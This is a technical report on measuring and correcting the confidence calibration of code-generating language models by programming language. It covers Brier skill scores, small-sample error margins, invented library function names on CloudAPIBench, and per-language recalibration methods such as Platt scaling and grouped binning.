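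Python: 0.83 × 0.04 + 0.17 × 0.64 = 0.142

Rare language: 0.53 × 0.04 + 0.47 × 0.64 = 0.322.

Brier scores are hard to compare across languages because they depend heavily on how often the assistant succeeds. An assistant that solves 5% of tasks and always reports 0.05 scores 0.0475, while one that solves half and always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the first looks stronger, but in both cases the reported confidence gives no information about which answers are correct.

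The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the assistant with a reference that always reports the success rate *r*. The reference has a Brier score of r(1 − r), so the skill score is

BSS = 1 − B ÷ [r(1 − r)].

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative value is worse. With each language's own success rate as the reference, the results are

Python: 1 − 0.1420 ÷ 0.1411 = −0.006

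Rare language: 1 − 0.3220 ÷ 0.2491 = −0.29.

Even a small positive skill score can be useful. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the website 538 reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions. In their own tests, stated confidence never scored above 0.02, even after rescaling.

A poor skill score can have two causes, which a short piece of algebra separates. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out step by step. Suppose the assistant reports the value pₖ for a share wₖ of its answers, and a share qₖ of those are right. Their average squared error is

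qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ.

Adding and subtracting qₖ² turns this into (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Averaging over all the reported values and rearranging the last term gives

B = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − r)² + r(1 − r).

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the success rate varies with the reported confidence, and it is zero if the assistant always reports the same number. Uncertainty depends only on the success rate. The skill score equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, which is why *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability. In the rare language, reliability is 0.0729, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.2491.

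The skill score alone doesn't distinguish bad calibration from low resolution. It is also undefined when the assistant gets everything right or everything wrong. It is unstable on small data sets, according to the forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre.

### Squared calibration error within a language

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, measure calibration within each group of questions. For a language *g*, the squared calibration error is

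E(g) = Σₘ [n(g, m) ÷ n(g)] × [acc(g, m) − conf(g, m)]².

The symbols mean the same as in ECE, but cover only answers in language *g*. This measure is known as the group average squared calibration error, or gASCE. In the example, E is 0.03² = 0.0009 for Python and 0.27² = 0.0729 for the rare language. Squaring gives larger gaps more weight, so the rare language's gap, which is nine times as wide as Python's, produces an error 81 times as large. Taking the square root returns the error to the original scale.

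Like ECE, this measure doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and it doesn't measure usefulness, so it should appear beside a skill score. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) reports both measures for generated code and groups answers by length and complexity as well as by language. A program can belong to several groups at once, such as Lua programs and long programs.

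### Skill that comes from mixing languages

Pooling can hide overconfidence and make forecasts with no skill appear skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where the weather is unpredictable from day to day but one island is warmer. Forecasts drawn at random from each island's usual weather have no skill on either island. But scoring the two sets of forecasts together makes them appear skilful, and this apparent skill grows with the difference between the two climates.

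Pooling answers from different languages can also make a confidence score look more informative than it is within each language. A score of 0.83 for every Python answer and 0.53 for every answer in the rare language has a skill score of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5 within each language. On the pooled answers, its skill score is 0.05, enough to meet the German weather service's minimum, and its AUROC is 0.58. The difference between the two scores helps someone who uses both languages see which one needs more checking, but it doesn't help a developer who uses only one language decide which answers to check.

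Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately. If a single figure is necessary, they suggest two formulas that use each group's own success rate as the reference. For the assistant that always reports 0.80, averaging the two skill scores by number of tasks gives −0.035, while averaging the two reference scores first gives −0.053. Anyone reporting a single figure should therefore state which formula they used.

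### What 100 tasks can show

The 53% is itself an estimate. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 100) = 0.098,

or about 10 points either way. That is precise enough to establish serious overconfidence, because even 63% is far below 80%. In Python, with 900 tasks, the margin is 2.5 points, so the 3 points of underconfidence are only just distinguishable from chance.

A reliability diagram needs far more data. If the assistant's scores in the rare language varied and the tester split the 100 answers into ten equal bins, each bin would hold ten answers. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error for each bin would be about 31 points. Reducing it to 10 points in every bin would take about 1,000 tasks.

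Small bins also push ECE upwards, because chance deviations count as calibration error. With ten answers and a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 12 percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated assistant whose scores were all close to 0.5 would therefore have an ECE of about 0.12 on 100 rare-language tasks split into ten bins of ten. On 900 Python tasks, also split into ten equal bins, its ECE would be about 0.04, a threefold difference caused only by the number of tasks.

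Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same inflation when they simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers and 15 bins. Real studies that score each language separately can have much less data. Campos and colleagues used 20 bins, and one of their benchmarks, McEval, has 1,707 problems in 40 languages. That is about 43 problems per language, or two per bin, before any are set aside for testing. They generated ten answers to each problem, but this helps less than having ten times as many problems would.

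### Getting more from a small sample

The simplest remedy is to use fewer bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. They also propose a "sweep", which increases the number of bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which wasn't true of CodeLlama on BigCodeBench. There, the sweep could stop at a single bin and hide this. For 100 tasks, three or four bins chosen in advance are a reasonable limit, and even with four bins of 25, the accuracy in each has a margin of error of up to 20 percentage points.

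A tester can also subtract the expected effect of chance. For the squared calibration error, this means subtracting acc(m) × [1 − acc(m)] ÷ [n(m) − 1] from each bin's squared gap. The correction lowers the rare language's error only from 0.0729 to 0.0704, because one bin of 100 answers has little noise. In bins of ten, the correction is about ten times as large. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that a similar correction for ECE helped most with many bins or few samples. For another fair comparison, the tester can repeatedly draw 100 Python tasks at random and score them with the same bins.

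The usual formula gives margins that are slightly too narrow for small samples. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The formula fails completely when an assistant solves none or all of the tasks. For 0 out of 20, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend and standard statistical software provides, runs from 0% to 16% in that case. For 53 out of 100, it runs from 43% to 62%.

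The bootstrap, which recalculates a result on random resamples of the data, doesn't solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals for accuracy are too narrow. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found the same for calibration error, especially when the error is small, and derived an interval that works better. They suggest that if this interval includes zero, a developer can call the model indistinguishable from a calibrated one. With 100 tasks, though, the interval may include zero only because the test was too small.

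Ten answers to each of 100 problems are not 1,000 independent results, because an assistant that fails a problem once will probably fail it again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the effect of repeated answers when the chance of solving each problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On that assumption, ten answers per problem reduce a 10-point margin of error to about 6 points, whereas treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a margin of 3 points.

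Translations of one problem are related in the same way. MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten human languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. When Miller grouped the translations of each problem together, the standard error was 1.88 times as large, making the result about as precise as one from 700 independent questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates such grouped errors.

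All versions of a problem should also stay in the same data split. If a tester adjusts confidence scores using the Python version of a problem and then checks them on the Lua version, the check is too easy. Campos and colleagues avoid this by dividing the data by problem, so all of a problem's answers and translations go into the same split.

Partial pooling helps when several rare languages have few tasks each. It estimates each language's accuracy from its own results and from those of similar languages. Bowyer and colleagues describe a suitable model for groups of related questions. If similar languages have an average accuracy of θ, and a language has *s* right answers out of *n*, its estimate is

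(s + dθ) ÷ (n + d).

The number *d* is how many tasks' worth of weight the average gets. If θ is 0.61 and *d* is 50, a language with 53 right out of 100 moves from 53% to 56%, and one with 4 right out of 10 moves from 40% to 57.5%. The method estimates *d* from how much the languages differ, but the default assumption in Bowyer and colleagues' model favours values around 1, which means hardly any pooling. A tester who expects the languages to be alike would have to change that assumption.

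The same approach works for the gap between confidence and accuracy if average confidence differs between languages. Either way, pooling can hide a language that really is unusual. The tester should choose which languages to pool before seeing the results, perhaps by rarity and resemblance to common languages, and publish the unpooled figures too.

### A fall in accuracy or a loss of discrimination

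An assistant can become overconfident in a rare language even if its confidence doesn't change. In the example, accuracy falls by 30 points from Python to the rare language while confidence stays at 0.80, so the gap (confidence minus accuracy) goes from −3 points to +27. The assistant may be no worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones, but the tester can only check this if the confidence scores vary between answers.

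Suppose the assistant gives half its answers in each language a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, so the average is still 0.80. The table compares Python with two possible results for the rare language.

| | Python | Rare language, ranking kept | Rare language, ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.9 | 93% | 63% | 53% |
| Accuracy at 0.7 | 73% | 43% | 53% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −3 points | +27 points | +27 points |
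| ECE | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Brier skill score | 0.06 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Brier skill score after removing the average gap | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

ECE is identical in the two rare-language cases, but the remedies differ. If the assistant has kept its ranking, subtracting 0.27 from every score makes it perfectly calibrated and gives it small positive skill. If it has lost its ranking, the same subtraction still leaves it worse than a constant score, and the tester needs a different source of confidence.

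High-scoring answers are 20 percentage points more accurate than low-scoring ones in both Python and the rare language, yet AUROC falls from 0.68 in Python to 0.60 in the rare language. In Python, low-scoring answers are almost four times as likely to be wrong as high-scoring ones (27% against 7%). In the rare language, they are only about one and a half times as likely (57% against 37%). A modest drop in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the confidence score itself has got worse.

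The two cases are also hard to tell apart with 100 tasks. With 50 answers at each level, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points. A sample large enough to easily show overconfidence may be too small to show whether recalibration would fix it. Using the same problems in both languages helps, because a different mix of easy and hard problems can also change AUROC.

### Reporting results by language

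A report on calibration should give the following for each language:

- the model, the set-up (single answers or an agent) and the rule for counting an answer as correct
- the number of different problems, the number of answers to each, and how many answers were refusals or contained no code
- accuracy with a 95% interval that allows for repeated problems, and average confidence beside it
- a reliability diagram showing the number of answers in each bin, and how the tester chose the bins
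- ECE or squared calibration error, with any correction for small samples
- AUROC, and the Brier skill score measured against that language's own success rate
- the skill score of a constant equal to the success rate, which should come out as zero if the calculation is right
- the unpooled results behind any combined figure, and the formula that combined them

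## Testing whether confidence drops for rare library functions

Under the first hypothesis about scarce training data, a model's confidence drops when it has to name a rare function, while under the second it stays high out of habit. Jain and colleagues tested this in 2024 with CloudAPIBench, a benchmark that sorts functions by how often they occur in public code. The models they tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones.

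### 622 calls to cloud services

Each of the 622 tasks is an unfinished piece of Python that uses an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. The code imports the library, connects to the service and includes a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group" (IAM is Amazon's system for managing access). It then stops at `response = client.`, and the model has to complete the call. Jain and colleagues created new tasks, with help from Claude 3 Sonnet, so that models couldn't repeat answers from their training data.

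Functions that occur up to 10 times in The Stack v2 count as rare, and those that occur more than 100 times count as common. The published percentages imply 267 tasks with rare functions, 205 with common ones and 150 in between. The occurrence counts are rough because they cover all the files related to a provider, not just those that use a particular service. For example, many Amazon services have a function called `list_tags_for_resource`, so that name would look common even for a service that hardly anyone uses.

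To check the answers, Jain and colleagues made stubs, which are empty functions with the same names and arguments as the real ones. A call is valid if Python can match it to the stub of the function that the task requires. For example, boto3's `upload_file` needs a file, a storage bucket and a name for the uploaded copy, so a call with only two arguments would fail. But a call that swapped the file and the bucket would pass, because the stub never contacts the service. The rates below are therefore probably a little higher than the share of calls that would work.

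| Model | Common functions | In between | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.8% | 69.3% | 32.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8% | 52.7% | 12.4% |

General coding ability helped little with rare functions. GPT-4o solved about twice as many HumanEval problems as StarCoder2-15B (90% against 44%), but it was only 14 percentage points better there. Of GPT-4o's 164 invalid calls to rare functions, 87 used a name that doesn't exist, 55 used the right function with the wrong arguments, and 22 used a real function that does something else.

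### The lowest token probability in a name

Jain and colleagues define the model's confidence in a function name as the lowest probability among the name's tokens. If a name has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.55, the mean is 0.87 and the minimum is 0.55. A tool that flags names below 0.8 would flag this one if it used the minimum but not the mean. The minimum can slightly overstate the model's probability for the whole name, which is the product of the token probabilities (0.52 here), but it can never understate it. The score leaves out the arguments because a model may split its probability among several equally good values.

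Across a range of models, calls with higher scores were more often valid, and Jain and colleagues describe the scores as well calibrated. They are better calibrated than the average token probability of a whole program. A function name has fewer harmless variations than a whole program, so a low probability is more likely to reflect real uncertainty.

However, the paper shows this relationship only for the benchmark as a whole and gives no calibration error or AUROC. As with pooled languages, the pattern could come from the difference between common and rare functions alone. Rare functions may also tend to have longer names, such as `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, and each extra token is another chance of a low value, so part of any drop in confidence could come from length rather than rarity.

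### How many errors were confident

In a later experiment in the same paper, the software looked up documentation whenever the name in the model's first attempt did not exist or scored below 0.8. So in tasks without a lookup, the name existed and scored at least 0.8. The paper doesn't report how many of those calls were wrong, but the last row below gives a minimum, calculated here from the paper's tables.

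| GPT-4o | Common functions | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 205 | 267 |
| Valid calls | 192 (93.7%) | 103 (38.6%) |
| Name missing or scored below 0.8 | 7 (3.4%) | 135 (50.6%) |
| Name real and scored at least 0.8 | 198 (96.6%) | 132 (49.4%) |
| Confident errors, at least | 6 (2.9%) | 29 (10.9%) |

For rare functions, GPT-4o wrote a real name with high confidence in 132 tasks, but only 103 of its calls were valid, so at least 29 of the confident calls were errors. The number could be as high as 77, because GPT-4o used a real name in 77 invalid calls. For the other four models, the minimum ranges from 1.5% of the rare-function tasks for Granite-Code-20B to 13.5% for CodeGemma-7B.

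The tables also suggest that confidence dropped for rare functions. GPT-4o invented 87 names for these functions, which would have caused lookups whatever their scores. Only low confidence can explain the other 48 lookups, which occurred in 27% of the 180 tasks where it wrote a real name. For common functions, low confidence can explain at most 7 lookups in 205 tasks. This supports the first hypothesis, at least for names that exist.

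Even with this drop, a high score was less trustworthy for rare functions than for common ones. In the same tables, when GPT-4o's score was at least 0.8, 93% to 97% of its calls to common functions were valid, compared with 42% to 78% for rare ones. Scores for common functions may have been closer to 1, which could explain part of this difference. GPT-4o's confidence in the function name may also have been justified in many of the failed calls. The score doesn't cover arguments, and at least 7 of the 29 confident errors, possibly all of them, used the right function with the wrong arguments.

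The calculation leaves out invented names that scored 0.8 or more, which are the most important evidence for the second hypothesis. Jain and colleagues don't say how confident GPT-4o was in its 87 invented names. A team with a complete list of a library's functions could catch these names without confidence scores, but it would still need to know whether the scores can identify invented names where no such list exists.

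### Looking up documentation only when needed

The lookup experiment was meant to improve the code. The model wrote a first attempt, the software searched the documentation for the function name in that attempt, and the model tried again with one page added to its prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's valid calls under three rules for when to use the lookup.

| When the software looked up a page | Common | In between | Rare | All tasks |
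|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Every time | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Missing name or confidence below 0.8 | 94.1% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Looking up a page every time did harm because Jain and colleagues had set the search to return the right page only half the time. Otherwise the model received the page for a different function, with an instruction to use it as a reference. A model about to write `upload_file` correctly might be shown `upload_part`, a real boto3 function that sends one piece of a large file, and switch to that. With constant lookup, GPT-4o's valid-call rate was close to 50% for all three groups of functions, roughly the rate it would have if it nearly always used the function on the page. Selective lookup left most of GPT-4o's correct first attempts unchanged, which helped even with rare functions.

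In tests on the much smaller StarCoder2-3B, lookup harmed calls to common functions unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. When the search always found the right function, giving the model only the function's name or a description raised the share of valid calls from 42% to 53%, while giving it a list of the function's arguments raised the share to 87%. The full documentation raised it to 89% but used about 13 times as many tokens as the list.

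The researchers didn't test the two triggers separately for GPT-4o, so it's unclear how much of its improvement came from the confidence score. For StarCoder2-3B, checking only whether the function name existed did no better on average than looking up a page every time (55.0% against 54.5%). This check preserved accuracy on common functions but missed many rare ones where the model had chosen a real but wrong function or misused the right one. The researchers also tuned the confidence threshold for StarCoder2-3B on the benchmark's own tasks, so the 0.8 threshold may work less well elsewhere, although selective lookup improved the average for all five larger models.

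Later studies confirm that unnecessary documentation does harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, gave small open models pages about numba-cuda, a library for running Python on graphics processors, along with ordinary HumanEval questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate fell from 85% to 59%. Another model, asked to check whether a dictionary's keys were all in the same case, tried to do it on the graphics processor. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, found a milder problem in JavaScript, where documentation reduced invented calls to web services but encouraged models to add arguments the task didn't need.

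Extra search results can lower a model's success rate even when the right function is among them. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,670 tasks that it had failed three times without documentation. It solved 71% when it received everything about the right function and nothing else, but 51% when it received the top five search results. When those results included the right function, its success rate was still 6 percentage points lower than with the right information alone.

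### Other ways to decide when to look something up

A tool without access to token probabilities could use the method in *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026). The software tests each model in advance on the functions in the documentation, records its errors and uses them to choose which pages to add. This test could work for a rare library with good documentation, although someone would have to repeat it for every new model.

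Ravuri (2026), in *RCL*, argues that a model can't state reliable confidence about private functions it has never seen. The proposed trigger uses the structure of the code to work out which internal functions a request needs, and searches again if the first search missed any that look unlike public code. In a pilot with nine requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 7 functions with this method and 10 without it. The pilot is far too small to show that the method works, and the method still relies partly on the model's own judgement of how familiar a name looks.

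Another option is to score the search results instead of the model's first attempt. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) reports an uncertainty score that detected wrongly retrieved functions with an AUROC of 0.735 for a GPT model and 0.791 for a Gemini model. The calibration errors were low, at 0.03 and 0.04, but there were only 26 relevant tasks per model. Even when the search found exactly the right functions, as it did for every task in one set of 13, the GPT model's code passed its tests in only ten.

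Constrained decoding avoids the decision by blocking any token that would lead to an illegal call. In Maninger and colleagues' tests, it eliminated illegal addresses and arguments and roughly tripled the share of correct calls when models had to write the whole call themselves. But it can distort confidence scores, because the software rescales the remaining probabilities. Suppose the fictional nimbusdrop has only two functions, `put` and `get`, and the model gives `upload_file` a probability of 0.95, `put` 0.04 and `get` 0.01. Blocking `upload_file` raises the probability of `put` to 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 0.80, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.8. A tester should therefore record the probabilities before any tokens are blocked.

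### New and private libraries

CloudAPIBench covers one programming language and very short answers, and the models tested on it date from 2024 or earlier, so its rates are weak evidence of how often current assistants invent functions. Newer studies are better evidence, but most use small models or measure something slightly different.

The gap is widest for functions that exist only inside one company. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) reports that in a Huawei project, four small models invented 85% of the project's own functions but only 13% of those from outside libraries. The high rate is unsurprising, since a model can't reproduce private names without access to the project's code. The rate doesn't show whether the models' confidence was low.

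Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on two libraries first released in 2024. On average, 26% of the models' calls to ndonnx, a library for building machine-learning models from array operations, were to functions that don't exist. For numba-cuda the average was only 8%, even though that library has four times as many functions. This is probably because numba-cuda took over functions that an older library, Numba, had long offered under the same names. A library can therefore be more familiar to a model than you would expect from its release date.

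When the prompt described exactly the functions each task needed, the share of invented calls fell to about 2% for both libraries. The models still solved only 13% to 25% of the numba-cuda tasks on the first attempt, because they left out necessary steps or misused the functions they were given. A confidence score for function names would miss most of these failures.

Worked examples may help more than lists of arguments. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 67% of the tasks when given only examples, compared with 43% when given the function's name and arguments. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) also found that example code was the most useful part of the documentation for less common libraries. Jain and colleagues got good results from argument lists, but their models had to write only a single matching call, whereas Liu and colleagues ran the whole program.

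### Outdated names

The second hypothesis is most plausible for functions that have changed, because the old names may be common in the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 generated files that used fast-changing Python libraries for building AI applications, and found import errors in 84. Of the 228 errors, 93 gave the wrong location for something that exists, while only 28 used a made-up name. In a separate example, code generated by GPT-5.2 imported a PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, although the library had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

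Newer models still have trouble with functions that change between library versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others on many versions of NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, without tools or extended reasoning. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower on changed functions than on stable ones. This gap is much smaller than the 55 points between common and rare functions for GPT-4o, but NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch are among the most widely used Python libraries. In Rust, *RustEvo²* (2025) reports a gap of 18 points for ten models (72.2% against 54.6%).

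In Cipollone and colleagues' tests, telling the models which version to use made no measurable difference, while supplying the documentation raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Most of the wrong names were real functions from the same library, so checking names against a list would catch few of these errors. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent wouldn't look anything up, because a model with outdated information about a function wouldn't detect that it was outdated. That is plausible, but their benchmark scores names and arguments, not confidence. Comparing the token probabilities of outdated and current names would test their argument.

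A model may keep using a library function the old way even when given the right documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on 270 library changes made after their training. Given only a short description of the change, the models tried to follow it in 75% of their answers, and 43% of those answers ran. Adding the documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. The models did worst on functions that kept their names but changed their arguments, where the old usage is nearly right. GPT-4o seems to have had the opposite problem in CloudAPIBench, following irrelevant documentation instead of using what it had correctly learned.

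Running the code exposes some outdated calls. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each require a particular version of a Python library, and the leading models of the time solved about half. When GPT-4.1 could see the error from one test and try again, its success rate rose from 49% to 63%. But an outdated function that still runs may produce no error. For these cases, a tool could compare the function's arguments in the project's version of the library with those in other versions, and look up the documentation whenever they differ, however confident the model is.

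## Testing and correcting confidence across languages

A tester can correct a confidence score that is consistently wrong in the same way. Suppose an assistant gives every answer in a rare language a score of 0.80, but 53% of the answers are right. Reporting 0.53 instead removes the error. The hard part is collecting enough tested answers in that language to find the right number.

In 2024, Spiess and colleagues found that code models' confidence scores were poorly calibrated before correction. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and a smaller model, CodeGen2, on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. Scores computed from token probabilities had expected calibration errors of 0.09 to 0.73, and the best skill score of any uncorrected method was about 0.05. Average token probability was much too high for completed lines, while the product of the token probabilities was usually close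 to zero for HumanEval programs, even though GPT-3.5 solved 65% of those problems. The study didn't compare programming languages, and its models are now old, but later researchers still use its main correction method.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, passes every raw score through the same S-shaped curve. If the raw score is *p*, the corrected score is

σ(a × ln p + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

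Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits *a* and *b* to a set of answers whose correctness is known. With a = 8 and b = 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.52 and a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.22. (Some researchers use *p* itself in the formula instead of its logarithm.) The table shows how this adjustment changed four of GPT-3.5's scores.

| Task | Confidence score | Calibration error before | Skill before | Skill after |
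|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing lines | Average token probability | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| Completing lines | Stated confidence | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval | Product of token probabilities | 0.63 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval | Average token probability | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.02 |

A skill score of about zero after scaling means that the raw score contained almost no useful information. If right and wrong answers have similar raw scores, the best fit puts *a* close to zero, and the formula returns nearly σ(b), the average success rate, for every answer. This causes the "bucket collapse" mentioned earlier, and stated confidence for completed lines is an example.

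Platt scaling also can't correct for differences between languages, because it gives two answers with the same raw score the same corrected score, whatever language they are in. In the earlier example of 900 Python answers and 100 in a rare language, 80% were right overall, so a single curve would leave every score at 0.80, which is still 27 points too high for the rare language.

A tester could fit a separate curve for each language, but this may take many tested answers. Spiess and colleagues found that scaling could need more than 64 to produce positive skill and kept improving into the hundreds. Using a curve fitted to other data is risky. For GPT-3.5, a curve fitted to one set of function-writing problems worked almost as well on another, and average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. But a curve fitted to line completion, where GPT-3.5 succeeded much less often, lowered skill on function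 writing from 0.12 to −1.28. A curve fitted to Python could fail just as badly in a language where the assistant is rarely right.

### Correcting groups of answers

In December 2025, Campos and colleagues tested confidence corrections that take the programming language into account. Three open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, each wrote ten answers to each of 5,714 problems from LiveCodeBench, MultiPL-E and McEval, 171,420 in total. The raw confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the *n*th root of their product) over everything the model wrote, including any reasoning. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, this score had a lower calibration error (0.29) than one based only on the tokens in the code (0.34).

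The researchers grouped the answers by language, by the length of the code and by its complexity. The simplest correction, group-wise regression, adds a fixed amount for every group an answer belongs to:

p + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …

Here *g* is 1 if the answer belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and the regression fits the amounts λ to minimize the Brier score. If the amounts are −0.10 for Lua and −0.15 for long programs, a long Lua program with a raw score of 0.80 gets a corrected score of 0.55.

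Group-wise regression makes average confidence match the success rate in every group, but individual confidence levels can still be wrong. For example, if a group has equal numbers of answers scoring 0.9 and 0.7, and both sets are right 53% of the time, subtracting 0.27 corrects the average but leaves scores of 0.63 and 0.43, each 10 points off.

Iterative grouped histogram binning corrects groups and confidence levels together:

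1. Round every score to the nearest of 20 values.
2. For each combination of group and value, such as Lua answers scoring 0.90, compare average confidence with the success rate.
3. Pick the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of all answers.
4. Shift the scores in that combination by the gap and round them again.
5. Repeat until the error in every group is small enough.

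For example, if 60% of the Lua answers with a confidence of 0.90 are right, the correction lowers their confidence to 0.60, grouping them with the Lua answers already at 0.60.

The last step can leave rare languages poorly calibrated. The loop stops once every group's squared calibration error, multiplied by the group's share of the answers, is at most 0.05. A language with a fortieth of the answers would contribute only 0.025 even with the worst possible error, 1, so the rule doesn't limit the error for groups that small. Small combinations also make the corrections noisy, since a gap based on a handful of answers may be chance.

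A variant called iterative grouped linear binning uses wider, overlapping ranges, such as all Lua answers scoring 0.60 or more. It fits a small Platt-style curve to the worst range instead of applying a fixed shift. It stops when a step doesn't improve the Brier score on separate validation answers. It also stops if the chosen range contains less than a minimum share of the data, so a team using it should set that minimum well below the share of its rarest language.

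The table gives skill scores on McEval, which covers 40 languages.

| Correction | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Platt scaling | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Group-wise linear regression | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Group-wise logistic regression | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.31 |
| Grouped histogram binning | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Grouped linear binning | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

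Linear regression with one amount per group did almost as well as the more elaborate linear binning. Histogram binning did worse than plain Platt scaling for all three models, possibly partly because its stopping rule was lenient.

When Campos and colleagues tested each kind of group alone on McEval, language helped most and complexity least. Language and length worked best as a pair, and all three together worked better still. McEval has different problems in each language, so some of the benefit of grouping by language could reflect harder problems in some languages. On MultiPL-E, where the languages share translated problems, linear regression using all the groups still raised Qwen3-Coder's skill to 0.30, from 0.06 under Platt scaling.

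These are pooled skill scores, which can rise merely because languages differ, and the paper doesn't report skill within each language.

Grouping by length may also have raised skill by picking out answers with no executable code, which a tool can detect without a confidence score. On LiveCodeBench, which is all Python, gpt-oss-20b's skill was 0.76 with linear binning and 0.19 with Platt scaling. Most of that model's failures were answers with no executable code, and once the researchers removed these, 90.8% of its answers were right. If answers without code counted as very short, the correction could have learned to give them low confidence.

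### The error in Rust

For individual languages, the paper prints squared calibration errors only for Qwen3-Coder on McEval, and only for four of the 40.

| Language | No correction | Platt scaling | Group-wise linear regression | Grouped linear binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Lua | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| C | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Rust | 0.556 | 0.250 | 0.037 | 0.036 |

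Rust is the clearest example of a language that needs its own correction. Measured by the square roots, the typical gap between confidence and success rate before correction was 25 percentage points in Python, 34 in Lua, 36 in C and 75 in Rust. Platt scaling reduced the Rust gap to 50 points, while grouped linear binning reduced it to 19.

The figures don't support rarity as the cause. Lua is the only rare language of the four, and its error was slightly smaller than that of C, which has far more public code. After Platt scaling, which fitted one curve to all 40 languages, Lua had the smallest error of all. Neither group correction in the table reduced it further, so the shared curve apparently suited Lua quite well. Group-wise logistic regression did cut Lua's error to 0.014, but it left Python with a larger error (0.076) than no correction.

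Small differences in the table mean little. McEval has about 43 problems per language, and the test used only some of them. Even with all of them, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Rust's error is too large for the small sample to explain, but its size is suspicious.

Confidence can't exceed 100%, so an overconfidence of 75 points leaves room for a success rate of about 25% at most. The true rate was probably lower. Qwen3-Coder seems to have solved about 61% of McEval, with an average raw confidence of roughly 0.9. A success rate of 10% to 15% in Rust would explain both the 75-point gap before scaling and the 50-point gap after it. (These are estimates calculated here from the paper's overall results.)

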